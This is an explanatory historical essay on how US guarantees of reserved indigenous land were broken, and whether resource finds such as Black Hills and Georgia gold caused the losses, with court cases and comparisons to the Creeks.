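# Valuable resources on reserved lands and the breaking of guarantees to the peoples who held them

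## What was promised to the peoples of reserved lands, and who could undo it?

Reserved land is land that a government has set aside for an indigenous people, whether or not they hold full title to it. Each reserve is backed by a guarantee, which is a treaty, statute, executive order or court-recognised right that reserves the land, or the wealth in it, for that people. Governments in North America, Australia and southern Africa have broken many such guarantees. Some of the best-known breaches followed a resource find, meaning the discovery, or a sudden rise in value, of something on or under the land that outsiders want. The United States, for example, took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877, three years after an Army expedition confirmed gold there.

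Cases like this suggest that guarantees to indigenous peoples may have failed because the land turned out to be valuable, but governments also took a good deal of reserved land where gold and oil played no part. It is hard to judge how much the resources mattered without knowing what the guarantees were and who had the power to cancel them. The answer also bears on whether territory or assets that the law sets aside for humans would stay theirs in an economy run mostly by AI systems.

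### The forms of guarantee

US courts have had to work out in detail what each kind of guarantee was worth, starting with treaties. The Senate ratified 370 treaties with tribes from 1778 until Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, by the count in the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Does the United States still make treaties with Indian tribes?*, and it never ratified at least 45 others that had been negotiated. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Shoshone Tribe of Indians* (1938) sets out the terms of one treaty. In 1868 the Shoshone gave up a reservation of 44.7 million acres across Colorado, Utah, Idaho and Wyoming in return for about 3.05 million acres in Wyoming for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The United States promised to keep outsiders off, and agreed that no later sale of the common land would bind the tribe unless a majority of the adult men signed. Treaties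 of the same years with the Sioux and with the Kiowa and Comanche required three-fourths, so on paper all these peoples could veto the sale of their common land.

From 1855 presidents also made reservations by executive order, withdrawing public land from sale. These reservations were quicker to create but much less secure. In 1875 and 1876 the president added some 5½ million acres to the Sioux reservation, chiefly to keep whiskey sellers off the far bank of the Missouri River. Orders of 1879 and 1884 returned the land to the public domain. The tribe sought compensation, but the U.S. Supreme Court denied it in *Sioux Tribe of Indians v. United States* (1942). The justices reasoned that only Congress may dispose of public land and that it had never authorised the president to give a tribe an interest that required compensation, so either Congress or the president could end such a reservation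 at will. A Senate committee estimated that in 1887 there were 56 executive reservations, covering perhaps 75 to 100 million acres. Congress stopped the creation of new ones in 1919 and took over the power to change their boundaries in 1927.

Congress could also reserve land by statute. By 1942 the government conceded that it owed a tribe compensation for taking land that a treaty or statute had reserved. This duty to compensate is the main legal difference between reserving land by treaty or statute and reserving it by executive order.

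The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the president to have a reservation surveyed and to divide the tribe's common land into parcels for individual members, a process called allotment. The United States held each parcel in trust for 25 years and then handed over full title. This was in one way a stronger guarantee for the individual than the tribe had ever had, since it ended in ordinary ownership, but it broke up the tribe's common land. The Bureau of Indian Affairs explains that parcels that left trust became subject to state and local taxes, and that land passed out of Indian hands as a result. Ownership of the parcels that stayed in trust was split among a growing number of heirs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Land and Ownership Statuses*, one allotment can have hundreds of owners, which makes it difficult to manage or use.

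Most Native American land today is trust land. The United States holds the legal title, while the tribe or individual keeps what the federal Office of Natural Resources Revenue calls the beneficial interest, roughly the right to use the land and receive its income. Trust land totals about 56.2 million acres, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *What is a federal Indian reservation?*, and individuals own about 10 million of them. Trust status exempts the land from state and local tax, but it also gives a federal official a say in how the owners use it. In January 1974 the Northern Cheyenne of Montana had to petition the Secretary of the Interior to withdraw his department's approval of coal leases and exploration permits on about 214,000 of their 433,740 acres. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (1974) announced that he granted part of the petition and denied part that June.

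### The surface and the minerals

The minerals under a piece of land (the mineral estate) can be owned separately from the surface, so a guarantee of one may not cover the other. In the Shoshone case, the government argued that the tribe had only a right to use the land, and that the timber and minerals had remained federal property. Those who made the treaty knew the reservation contained minerals, including gold, oil and coal. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument, holding that minerals are part of the land and that judges should read a treaty as the Indians who signed it would naturally have understood it. Under this ruling, if a treaty did not mention the minerals, the tribe owned them.

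Congress could also deliberately separate ownership of the land surface from ownership of the minerals beneath it. In 1926 it gave surface parcels to individual Northern Cheyenne and reserved the coal for the tribe. After fifty years, the coal under each parcel was to pass to the parcel's owner. Demand for energy drove up the coal's value during the 1960s, and the tribe later gave a conservative estimate of $2 billion. In 1968, eight years before the transfer date, Congress cancelled the transfer and left the minerals with the tribe permanently. The parcel owners claimed a property right in the minerals, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Northern Cheyenne Tribe v. Hollowbreast* (1976) that they had no such right, so Congress owed them no compensation.

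The tribe gained in this case, which otherwise looks like a typical example of a resource find undoing a guarantee. Congress worried that the third of parcel owners who lived off the reservation would control strip mining next to those who lived on it, and that luck would decide which families had coal. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled similarly in *United States v. Jim* (1972), letting Congress widen the group that shared the mineral royalties from one part of a reservation, reasoning that the tribe held title and its individual members did not. An individual's expected share of tribal minerals had little legal protection unless Congress had clearly granted it.

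### The power of Congress

The consent clauses in the treaties, which look like the strongest promise of all, did little to bind Congress, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) made clear. The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 had set apart a reservation in what is now Oklahoma for the Kiowa and Comanche, and the Apache joined them there. Its twelfth article made any cession of the common land invalid without the signatures of three-fourths of the adult men. In October 1892 three federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to give each member an allotment. The tribes would surrender the rest, about 2.15 million acres suitable for farming and grazing, for $2 million.

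The local Indian agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, a count by which the 456 signatures exceeded the required three-fourths. When the Senate asked in 1899, the Interior Department worked from a payment roll and found the signatures 23 short if adulthood began at 21, and 87 short if it began at 18. The Indians also alleged that interpreters had misled them about the terms, including the price, which they understood to be $2.50 an acre when the agreement allowed about $1. A council of 571 men petitioned Congress not to proceed, but in June 1900 Congress enacted the agreement, with changes that the tribes had never approved, as one section of a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. A Kiowa named Lone Wolf sued a year later, and the president opened the land to settlers in August 1901 while the appeal was pending.

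The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf, holding that Congress has plenary power over the tribes and can override an Indian treaty by ordinary statute, just as it can a treaty with a foreign nation. The justices declined to examine the alleged fraud or count the signatures, which they considered matters for Congress alone. They presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, and described the exchange of land for money as "a mere change in the form of investment". They relied on a decision from the previous month, in which they had refused to stop the government from authorising oil and mineral leases on Cherokee land over the Cherokee Nation's objection. But the Court did not mention minerals in its account of the Kiowa and Comanche reservation, where the broken promise concerned farms and pasture.

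In the 1930s the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress must pay for treaty land that it takes from a tribe, but it left this power in place, and a tribe still cannot refuse to give up the land. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), which concerned the Black Hills, the Court also abandoned the presumption that Congress had acted in good faith. Judges must now examine the historical record to decide whether Congress made a real effort to give the tribe the full value of its land. If it did, it acted as a trustee exchanging one asset for another. If it did not, there was a taking, a seizure of property for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation.

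The doctrine of plenary power still stands, though two of the nine justices oppose it. Under this doctrine, Congress could dissolve a tribe on its own, for any reason or none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule*. In November 2025 the Court declined to hear a challenge to the 1886 decision from which much of the doctrine grew. Justice Neil Gorsuch (2025), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented in *Veneno v. United States*, arguing that the doctrine has no basis in the Constitution and rests on old prejudices about weak and dependent peoples. He also pointed out that in 2023 the Court had insisted that Congress's authority over Indians must come from the Constitution.

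### How a guarantee fails

A promise to a people can fail in four ways, some of which leave the people holding title to the land. The government may take the title, as it did with most of the Kiowa and Comanche reservation. It may let outsiders in, as the United States did in 1878 when it settled a band of Arapahoe on the Shoshone reservation without Shoshone consent. The courts eventually treated that as the taking of half the land. Someone may remove the land's wealth while the people keep the title, which is a danger in any lease the owners never agreed to. Or mining and its waste may make the land unsafe to live on, leaving the people with title to land they cannot use. One kind of failure often leads to another. A count of lost acres would miss the last two kinds.

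### Two claims that sound alike

"Guarantees failed because the land became valuable" can mean two things. The strong claim is that most broken guarantees failed because of a resource find. The weak claim is that a find made failure more likely, faster or more complete. Evidence for the weak claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the strong one. Suppose, for example, that ten of 100 reserves have a find.

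| Invented example | Guarantee broken | Guarantee kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves with a find | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Reserves without a find | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| All reserves | 53 | 47 | 100 |

In this world, 80% of the reserves with a find fail, against 50% of the rest, so the weak claim is true and finds are dangerous. But only 8 of the 53 failures, about 15%, involve a find, so the strong claim is false by a wide margin. Even that count overstates the effect of finds. If the ten reserves with finds would otherwise have failed at the same rate as the other ninety, five of them would have failed anyway, and finds account for three extra failures.

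The strong claim, that finds cause most failures, would not hold at these rates even if every reserve had a find. Of 100 reserves, 80 would fail, but 50 of those would have failed without one. For finds to cause most failures, they would have to make a reserve more than twice as likely to fail if every reserve had one, and more than eleven times as likely if only one in ten did. The strong claim therefore depends heavily on how often reserves without finds failed. Someone who studies only the famous gold and oil cases sees eight failures in ten reserves and misses the 45 failures among reserves without finds.

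The strong claim is true by definition if "valuable" land means any land that outsiders want, because nobody seizes land that nobody wants. The claim is informative only if ordinary demand for farms and pasture doesn't count as a find. Under that definition, the Kiowa and Comanche loss is a case of a guarantee that failed without a find. Counting acres instead of reserves might also change the result, since a count of reserves gives small and large ones the same weight.

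### Telling whether a find was the cause

Failure rates are not available for real cases, but four tests help show whether a find caused a loss. The first is timing. If settlers were already trespassing or officials were already drafting a cession before the find, it may have sped up or enlarged the loss but did not start it. The Northern Cheyenne coal passes this test as a cause because Congress let its promise to the parcel owners stand for 42 years and withdrew it only after the coal had become worth mining. Dates need care because rumours of gold can bring people in well before anyone confirms it.

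It is harder to establish whether similar land without a find stayed reserved, because a fair match needs the same legal form and similar neighbours in the same years. This comparison comes closest to the logic of the hundred reserves. The Sioux land east of the Missouri returned to the public domain within a decade, and minerals played no part. If prospectors had found silver there in 1878, the silver would now seem to explain the loss.

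When a government takes only part of a reserve, whether it took the valuable part is evidence of its motive. A boundary drawn tightly around a goldfield suggests that the government wanted the gold. The Shoshone reservation had known deposits of gold, oil and coal, but in 1878 the tribe lost a half share in the whole reservation, and that share went to the Arapahoe as a place to live. Boundaries are weaker evidence where the minerals lie under the best farmland, because the government may have wanted either.

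Finally, documents can show whether the people who made the decision gave the resource as their reason. In the 1980 case the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed a list of what a judge should read: acts of Congress, committee reports, officials' statements to Congress and the reports of commissions sent to treat with the tribes. The papers on the Sioux land across the Missouri are unusually clear, and many of the letters are about whiskey. But public reasons can be a cover. Legislators who wanted a cession had good reason to describe it as benefiting the Indians, particularly while the courts refused to examine whether that was true. Private letters between officials deserve more weight than the preamble to a statute because they were not written to persuade a tribe or a judge.

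## Did gold cause the seizure of the Black Hills?

The Black Hills are the best-known case of a guarantee broken after a resource find, and officials left enough letters and reports to apply all four tests. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the events in its 1980 decision, *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, which Justia publishes in full. But the Court reversed the order of two key events, and their order affects how far gold explains the seizure.

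### The treaty and the gold rush

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 ended a war that the Sioux had largely won. Red Cloud, a leader of the Oglala Sioux, had besieged the Army's forts along the Bozeman Trail until the government agreed to abandon them, as Potter recounts in *The Greatest Gathering of Indians Ever Assembled* (2016). The trail ran through Sioux hunting grounds to the new Montana goldfields. The treaty set apart the Great Sioux Reservation, about half of present-day South Dakota, with the Black Hills at its western end. The United States promised to keep outsiders off the reservation, and the Sioux could cede land only if three-fourths of the adult men signed.

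Two other terms later became important. The treaty barred white settlers from "unceded" land to the west and let the Sioux hunt there as long as there were enough buffalo to justify the chase. The government also promised a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day, for four years, to anyone on the reservation who could not live without them.

Rumours of gold in the Black Hills went back to the 1830s. In July 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer led about a thousand men there to find a site for a fort. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians*, the treaty allowed this but not a search for gold, and Custer had brought two prospectors at his own expense, who found gold. The country was in the second year of a depression, and within a year more than a thousand miners had entered the Hills. Custer's reports also praised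 the timber, grazing and soil, so some people who wanted the Hills opened may have wanted farms.

The Army tried at first to keep the miners out, though its commanders had little enthusiasm for the job. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to use force against prospecting parties, but in the same instructions he promised his "cordial support" to settlers if Congress ended the Sioux title. General George Crook evicted many miners in July 1875, after suggesting that they record their claims for the day the country opened. Potter adds that the Army had too few soldiers to watch all the routes into the Hills.

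### The offer and the secret decision

The government sent a commission to buy the Hills before it withdrew the Army, although the Supreme Court's account puts the withdrawal first. The Secretary of the Interior appointed the commission in June 1875, its talks failed in September, and President Ulysses S. Grant decided in November to stop resisting the miners. Potter reads the commission's instructions as a sign that the government still considered itself bound by the treaty, including the rule on signatures. So for about a year after the find, the administration was trying to get the gold by consent.

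The commission negotiated badly. Perhaps 20,000 Sioux and their allies gathered near the Red Cloud Agency in Nebraska. Senator William Allison, who led the commission, opened by offering to rent the Hills and return them once miners had dug out all the gold, and his audience laughed. The commission offered $400,000 a year, or $6 million to buy them outright. The Supreme Court put the Sioux asking price at $70 million, but in Potter's account the speakers wanted $7 million or more, plus government support for seven generations, and only some reports mentioned $70 million. If the lower figure is right, the two sides were not far apart on cash. Other Sioux would not sell at any price. One of them, Little Big Man, brought armed followers to threaten the chiefs who seemed willing.

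As the council closed, Red Cloud and the Brulé leader Spotted Tail hinted that further talks might succeed, but the commissioners wanted no more. They advised the government to set its own terms and then inform the Sioux, according to HistoryNet.

On 3 November 1875 Grant met his secretaries of war and the interior, with Sheridan and Crook, at the White House. North Dakota Studies' *The Coming Battle* lists two decisions: the Army would leave the miners alone, and it would prepare to force the Sioux living off the reservation to move onto it. Sheridan passed on the first decision in a confidential letter six days later. The order barring miners would formally stay in force, but troops were to offer no fixed resistance. The second decision affected bands that had never signed the 1868 treaty. According to Smithsonian magazine, Grant's circle blamed these bands for frightening the reservation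 chiefs out of a sale, and expected the chiefs to agree to sell once the Army had beaten the bands.

The administration gave these bands until 31 January 1876 to report to the reservation. Winter made this impossible, and the Army then attacked. On 25 June the Sioux and Cheyenne destroyed Custer's command at the Little Bighorn, but by the following May the last of the fighting bands had surrendered or fled to Canada.

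### Food for signatures

The government's treaty duty to supply rations lapsed in 1872. Congress still spent more than $1 million on them in each of the next two years because the Sioux could not yet support themselves by farming. In May 1875 Grant told visiting chiefs that the rations now came only out of kindness and that they must give up the Black Hills or lose the rations.

The threat to withhold rations became much stronger during the war. The Army took the horses and weapons of the Sioux who surrendered, which left them unable to hunt and entirely dependent on the agencies for food. In August 1876 Congress passed a spending bill that withheld funding for further rations until the Sioux ceded the Black Hills and gave up their hunting grounds outside the reservation. Some historians have treated this as revenge for the Little Bighorn. The Supreme Court doubted that the bill's timing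 supported this view, and Grant had made the same threat more than a year before the battle.

A second commission, under George Manypenny, a former commissioner of Indian affairs, reached the agencies in September with a treaty already written. It showed the text only to chiefs and leading men, and about 10% of the adult men signed. Scherer (2004) writes in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* that they signed under military duress. Manypenny later wrote that the war had begun at the White House in November 1875 and called it a crime.

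Congress enacted the agreement on 28 February 1877 without the missing signatures. The Act took well over seven million acres, including the Hills. It also ended the hunting rights and allowed three wagon roads across the remaining land. The Sioux were to receive fixed rations until they could support themselves, on condition that their children attended school and that Sioux living on land fit for farming worked.

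### A century in court

The Sioux could not sue until 1920, when Congress passed a special act allowing it. In 1923 they filed their claim with the Court of Claims, which heard demands for money against the federal government. The court dismissed the case in 1942, holding that the act gave it no authority to ask whether Congress had paid enough and that the Sioux had only a moral claim. They lost again in 1954 before the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to hear old tribal grievances. The commission reopened the case four years later, after the Sioux complained that their former lawyer had given the commission an inadequate record. In 1974 it ruled by four votes to one that the 1877 Act was a taking.

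The Court of Claims overturned that ruling in 1975, saying it had already decided the question in 1942. It still doubted that anyone would ever find "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" by the government in American history. Those dealings entitled the Sioux to about $17.5 million, but a taking would also entitle them to interest, which at 5% a year since 1877 came to five times the value of the land. In 1978 Congress therefore told the court to decide the question again, ignoring its earlier judgment. The court found a taking, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1980 by eight votes to one. The Sioux have refused the money, which is now more than $2 billion according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

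The result depended on the "good faith effort" test, under which a court asks whether Congress honestly tried to pay a tribe what its land was worth. If Congress did, it owes nothing more, even if the price later proves somewhat wrong. The Court of Claims had devised the test in 1968 to reconcile *Lone Wolf* with later rulings that Congress must pay for treaty land it takes.

The Supreme Court applied the test to what Congress had offered in 1877. The 1868 treaty already required the schools and farm instruction in the Act, so only the rations could count as payment. But Manypenny's commission, the committees that approved the Act and the members who spoke for it had never suggested that the rations were worth as much as the Hills. The conditions on the food also looked like a way to make the Sioux submit. The government argued that it had eventually spent at least $43 million on rations,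 far more than the $17.1 million the land was worth in 1877. The justices answered that nobody in 1877 had expected to feed the Sioux for so long, and that the test concerned what Congress believed it was paying at the time. They concluded that the rations were compensation for the loss of the hunting life rather than payment for the Hills.

The test is whether Congress made an honest attempt to pay full value for the land, whatever its reason for wanting it. The Sioux would still have won if Congress had wanted the Hills for sheep and offered the same rations, and they would have lost if it had honestly tried to pay the full value of a goldfield, even though gold would have been just as much the reason for the cession. The judgment establishes that the government took the Hills without fair payment, but whether gold was the cause has to be determined from the historical evidence.

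### Rehnquist's objections

Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, thought the case should not have been before the Court. Congress could have voted to pay the Sioux the interest if it thought they deserved it, but their lawyer admitted that he had been unable to persuade it to do so. Instead, Congress had ordered the Court of Claims to retry a case that court had already decided, with no new evidence and no change in the law, and Rehnquist thought only judges could do that. The majority answered that Congress had only waived a defence that belonged to the government, as other defendants may, and had left the Court of Claims free to rule against the Sioux again.

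Rehnquist also preferred the 1942 court's version of the history. In that version, the government tried to keep the miners out and failed, feared a war between settlers and Sioux, did its best to buy the Hills, and finally imposed an exchange it believed was good for both sides. The Sioux received 900,000 acres of grazing land to the north and food for as long as they needed it. Rehnquist quoted two dissenting judges of the Court of Claims, who had asked what the ration money was for if it was not for the Hills. He thought it unfair to judge men who had acted under pressure a century earlier by the standards of "revisionist" historians.

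This account is right that soldiers evicted miners, that the government tried to buy the Hills before seizing them, and that the Sioux needed the food. But the 1942 findings relied heavily on the presumption that Congress had acted in good faith, which the majority had just rejected, and the exchange looks much less benevolent in light of the events of November 1875. Grant stopped protecting the Hills while leaving the ban on miners officially in place, and set a deadline that the hunting bands could not meet.

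Rehnquist quoted the historian Ray Billington, who saw the western wars as the end of three centuries of conflict along the frontier. If Billington was right, the Sioux would probably have lost the Hills under any president. In ICT's *Native History Indian Agent Report Leads to Great Sioux War*, historian Tim Lehman says the administration could have honoured the treaty and removed the miners, though voters would have disliked it. Both views can be partly true. Gold made the treaty politically harder to keep, and Grant chose not to keep it.

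### Applying the four tests

The timing strongly supports gold as the cause. Before 1874, the government was pressing the Sioux to give up hunting in Nebraska, and Sheridan wanted more forts around the reservation. Private pressure did come before Custer's report, but it was also for gold. Potter mentions Charles Collins, a Sioux City newspaper editor who had promoted mining in the Hills for several years and organised expeditions. Potter describes no official plan to buy the Hills before the find, and the government had a commission on its way within a year of it.

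The new boundary also suggests that the government wanted the gold. Congress took nearly everything between two meridians, including good land in the Belle Fourche valley, rather than following the edge of the goldfield. But it took the end of the reservation where the gold was, and in the same Act it added 900,000 acres of pasture to the reservation in the north. If Congress had mainly wanted grazing land, it would hardly have given some away.

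The documents conflict. After the Little Bighorn, Secretary of War J. Donald Cameron told Congress that the discovery of gold had "not caused this war", and blamed the warlike young men of the hunting bands. He enclosed a report by an Indian Bureau inspector, Erwin Watkins. In the extract printed in littlebighorn.info's *Forty-Fourth Congress, First Session*, Watkins accuses these bands of robbing and fighting settlers, the Crows, the Mandans and other tribes, and urges a winter attack. Cameron left out Sheridan's confidential letter about the miners. Sheridan had also written privately that Washington had summoned him to discuss the Black Hills. Smithsonian magazine suggests that Grant's circle ordered the Watkins report or even wrote it. That may be so, but the evidence is the report's timing and Watkins's ties to the men involved, and no surviving order proves it.

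Grant contradicted his secretary of war within months. In his *Eighth Annual Message*, published by the Miller Center, he told Congress in December 1876 that the fighting had "grown out of the avarice of the white man" in search of gold. He added that if troops had been sent to remove the miners, most would have deserted. The claim about desertion was a convenient excuse, since Crook's men had cleared many miners the summer before, but the admission about gold is hard to dismiss. In a *Special Message* later that month, Grant recommended the Manypenny agreement partly because it would give citizens a clear right to enter country they had already occupied and could no longer be kept out of.

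### The farmland lost in 1889

The case for gold is much weaker on the last test, whether the Sioux kept similar land where no gold was found. In 1889 Congress broke up the rest of the Great Sioux Reservation into six smaller ones and opened about nine million acres to homesteaders, who wanted farms and pasture. The Sioux held this land under the same treaty as the Black Hills, and they lost more of it in 1889 than the 1877 Act had cut from the reservation. They had already lost the executive-order land east of the Missouri.

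The method was different in 1889, though. The government collected the signatures of three-fourths of the adult men and agreed to pay for the land by the acre. The Sioux had little freedom to refuse, having seen Congress act without their signatures twelve years earlier, but there was no war, and the government followed the treaty's procedure at least in form. Gold seems to have determined which land the government took first and how harshly it did so. It probably did not determine whether the Sioux would keep all the land they were promised. Without gold, the Hills might have stayed in Sioux hands longer, since mountains are poor farmland, but their timber and grazing had already attracted notice in 1874.

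Counting all the land gives a similar answer. By Smithsonian magazine's figures, the Lakota, or western Sioux, have lost more than 55 million of the 60 million acres promised to them in 1868. Those figures evidently include the hunting grounds outside the reservation. The tract containing the Hills is only about an eighth of that loss. Gold may have caused a larger share, because the same war and the same Act also ended the hunting rights. But those rights were due to expire when the buffalo were gone, with or without gold in the Hills.

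The comparison with 1889 may understate the importance of gold, because some of the demand for farmland that year may have come from the gold rush. After 1877 the reservation lay between the new mining settlements in the Hills and older settlements east of the Missouri, and Congress had already demanded roads across it. Miners needed food and supplies, and their presence made the land in between more attractive to farmers, merchants and railway builders.

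## Did gold cause the removal of the Cherokee and the rejection of the California treaties?

The Sioux had held their treaty for six years when Custer's expedition found gold in the Black Hills. The order of events was different in two earlier American gold rushes that cost indigenous peoples their land. Georgia's politicians had demanded Cherokee land for a generation before anyone reported gold there. In California, the rush was already under way when federal commissioners first promised land to the peoples who lived there. Dates are especially important for interpreting the Cherokee case, which also comes up in debates about whether AI systems would respect human property.

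| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1802 | The United States promises Georgia that it will end Indian title in the state |
| July 1827 | The Cherokees adopt a written constitution |
| December 1828 | Georgia extends its laws over Cherokee land |
| August 1829 | A newspaper prints the first documented report of gold in Georgia |
| May 1830 | Congress passes the Indian Removal Act |
| December 1830 | Georgia claims the mines and orders a survey of the land |
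| 1832 | The Supreme Court rules against Georgia in *Worcester*, and the state starts giving out the land by lottery |
| 1835 | A minority of Cherokees sign the Treaty of New Echota |
| 1838–39 | The Army removes the Cherokees |

### Two promises about the same land

In the Treaty of Hopewell of 1785, the United States recognised a Cherokee border and made American settlers inside it subject to Cherokee law, according to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*. In the Compact of 1802, it pledged to Georgia that Native Americans would leave the state, which was hard to reconcile with the treaty. In return for that pledge and $1.25 million, Georgia gave up its claims to land further west, according to Infoplease's *Georgia, state, United States*. President James Monroe considered the pledge conditional. He told the Senate in 1824 that the compact left the Indians' title intact and did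 not oblige the United States to remove anyone by force, the ethnographer James Mooney records in *Myths of the Cherokee*.

The government could keep both promises only while the Cherokees kept selling land, and they stopped in the 1820s. Their National Council announced that it would refuse all further requests for land and made selling national land a capital crime. The Cherokees then adopted a constitution in 1827, and Georgia's legislature responded with resolutions claiming the right to take the land by any means it chose.

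On 20 December 1828 Georgia's legislature added the Cherokee territory to five counties. It declared Cherokee law void from June 1830 and barred Indians from testifying in any case that involved a white person. A year later the legislature made it a crime to stop a Cherokee from emigrating or ceding land. Anyone who killed a person for doing either would be hanged. GAGenWeb's *Georgia Legislative Acts* reproduces both Acts, and neither mentions gold.

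Mooney thought the pressure on the Cherokees had been "for land only" until miners struck gold near present-day Dahlonega in about 1828. He repeated a story that a Cherokee boy had found a nugget by the Chestatee River around 1815, and noted that the Cherokees lost the land east of the river within four years. Gold may therefore have contributed to an earlier cession, but Mooney was writing about eighty years later. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Gold Rush* dates the first documented evidence to 1 August 1829, when a newspaper reported two new mines in Habersham County.

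The notice added that Georgians had long expected the Carolina goldfields to extend into their state, so some of them may have wanted the minerals before anyone found any. *A Documentary History of Cherokee Removal*, an online collection of newspaper items and letters, shows little sign of this. Dozens of its entries from 1827 and 1828 concern the constitution, emigration and Georgia's jurisdiction. Its first entry about gold, from April 1829, describes mining machinery in North Carolina.

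### Miners, soldiers and the Georgia Guard

By the spring of 1830, according to a report in *Niles' Register*, 4,000 miners were at work along a single creek. The Cherokees called the influx the Great Intrusion. Federal troops tried to clear the miners out, but the state courts released some of them. Augustin Clayton, the state judge for the district, said in April that he could not expel the miners until Georgia passed a law against the digging.

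Governor George Gilmer wanted the gold for the state. *Gold and the Public* (2024) describes his attempt, which eventually failed, to put the mines under public ownership and ban private mining. His June 1830 proclamation against gold digging applied to the Cherokees as well as the intruders. The editors of the Cherokee newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, replied in *Georgia Claims Cherokee's Gold, 1830* that if Georgia could drive the Cherokees from their mines, it could drive them from everything else they owned. That autumn, federal troops arrested more than a hundred people at the upper mines. They released the Cherokees after a night under guard and, as the Cherokee Phoenix reported, ordered them not to dig again.

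Gilmer called the legislature into session early to deal with the gold. In December 1830 the legislature declared that the mines belonged to Georgia, gave him $20,000 and authority to seize them with soldiers, and set a penalty of four years' hard labour for unauthorised digging. Gilmer asked President Andrew Jackson to withdraw the federal troops, and they left. Georgia later jailed a Cherokee named Canatoo for digging gold. Judge Clayton ruled against the state in an opinion that treated the land as Cherokee property, but Gilmer disregarded the decision and wrote to his commander in the gold region that he would still enforce the law.

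The gold rush changed who had armed control of Cherokee country. In 1830 federal soldiers were evicting the miners, and by early 1831 Georgia had its own force there, the Georgia Guard. The Act that let the governor raise this guard "for the protection of the mines" also required white residents to obtain a licence and swear an oath to Georgia. Mooney believed that legislators meant the oath to drive out missionaries who sided with the Cherokees. The guard arrested several who refused the oath, including Samuel Worcester, and Georgia sent him to prison.

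His appeal led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). According to CUNY's *Case Summary Worcester v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws had no force, and that only the federal government could deal with it. The Cherokees' victory did them little good because Jackson refused to enforce the ruling. Seventy years later, Lone Wolf lost his case because the justices would not question Congress.

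Jackson had also weakened their government by diverting the annual payment that the United States owed it under earlier treaties. The Cherokee Nation used this money to run its schools and newspaper. In 1830, Mooney writes, Jackson ordered the federal agent to divide it among individual Cherokees instead, which gave each of them about 42 cents.

### Farm lots and gold lots

Georgia gave the land away without waiting for a treaty. In December 1830 the legislature ordered surveyors to divide the whole Cherokee territory into farm-sized lots of 160 acres. A year later it set aside roughly a third of the districts for a separate lottery of 40-acre gold lots. The final division was 33 gold districts, according to Georgia Archives' *1832 Gold Lottery*, and 60 districts of farm lots. Winners paid a fee of $10 for a gold lot or $18 for a farm lot.

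Georgia barred anyone who had mined in the territory since June 1830 from drawing for gold lots, so the miners who had started the rush could not legally win one. A Cherokee head of family could stay on 160 acres but received no deed, and the legislature could evict him at any time. Mooney adds that the state cancelled most debts that white people owed to Cherokees by voiding any contract without two white witnesses.

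The lotteries are good evidence that Georgia wanted more than gold. It could have taken only the mining districts, but it took all the Cherokee land inside its borders and gave out almost two-thirds of the districts in a draw for farmland. The gold districts probably covered more land than contained gold, because the legislature had decided in advance that they would make up about a third of the total.

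### The price of removal

In 1835 a small group of Cherokees who thought resistance hopeless signed the Treaty of New Echota without the authority of their government. They exchanged the nation's land for $5 million, payment for buildings and moving costs, and a tract in what is now Oklahoma that the United States promised to protect from trespassers. Principal Chief John Ross collected 16,000 Cherokee signatures against the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokees, held them in stockades, and marched them west.

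In *The Price of Cherokee Removal* (2012), the economists Matthew Gregg and David Wishart estimate both the social costs of removal and the income it transferred from one group to another. The social costs are losses that benefited nobody, such as deaths and abandoned harvests, while the transfers include land taken without fair payment. The largest cost to the Cherokees was the land for which they received no compensation, followed by the farm output they lost by moving. American taxpayers bore about 44% of the total social cost. Relative to one year's income, removal cost the Cherokees more than any major war has cost the American population.

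The death toll is the most disputed part. The usual estimate is at least 4,000, or a fifth of the nation, but Gregg and Wishart put it considerably lower. Their paper gives the ceded area as 7,882,240 acres across four states, according to the summary *March of Tears* (2018). At $5 million, that is about 63 cents an acre.

Much of what the Cherokees lost was agricultural. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, used statistical records from the period to show that most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed. This contradicts the claim by supporters of removal that the Cherokees were making little progress as farmers and would do better away from white people. It also shows that the land was valuable even without gold. The gold did not last long, and by the early 1840s, just after the last Cherokees had left, miners were struggling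 to make a living from the streams.

### The Creeks lost their land without a gold rush

The Creeks of Georgia are an unusually close comparison because they faced the same state government, under the same compact, and lost their land to the same kind of lottery. Georgia gave out Creek land in 1805, 1807, 1820, 1821 and 1827, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Land Lottery System*. All five lotteries came before the first documented report of gold in the state. The Choctaw and Chickasaw also went west in the 1830s, from cotton country in Mississippi that had no gold rush.

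The Creeks and the Cherokees are not a perfect comparison. Jackson had beaten the Creeks in war in 1814, which left them less able to refuse removal, while the Cherokees had a constitution, a newspaper and lawyers who could win in the Supreme Court. Without gold on their land, the Cherokees might have held out longer than the Creeks did. But the Indian Removal Act covered the eastern tribes in general, and gold in north Georgia can't explain a policy that broad.

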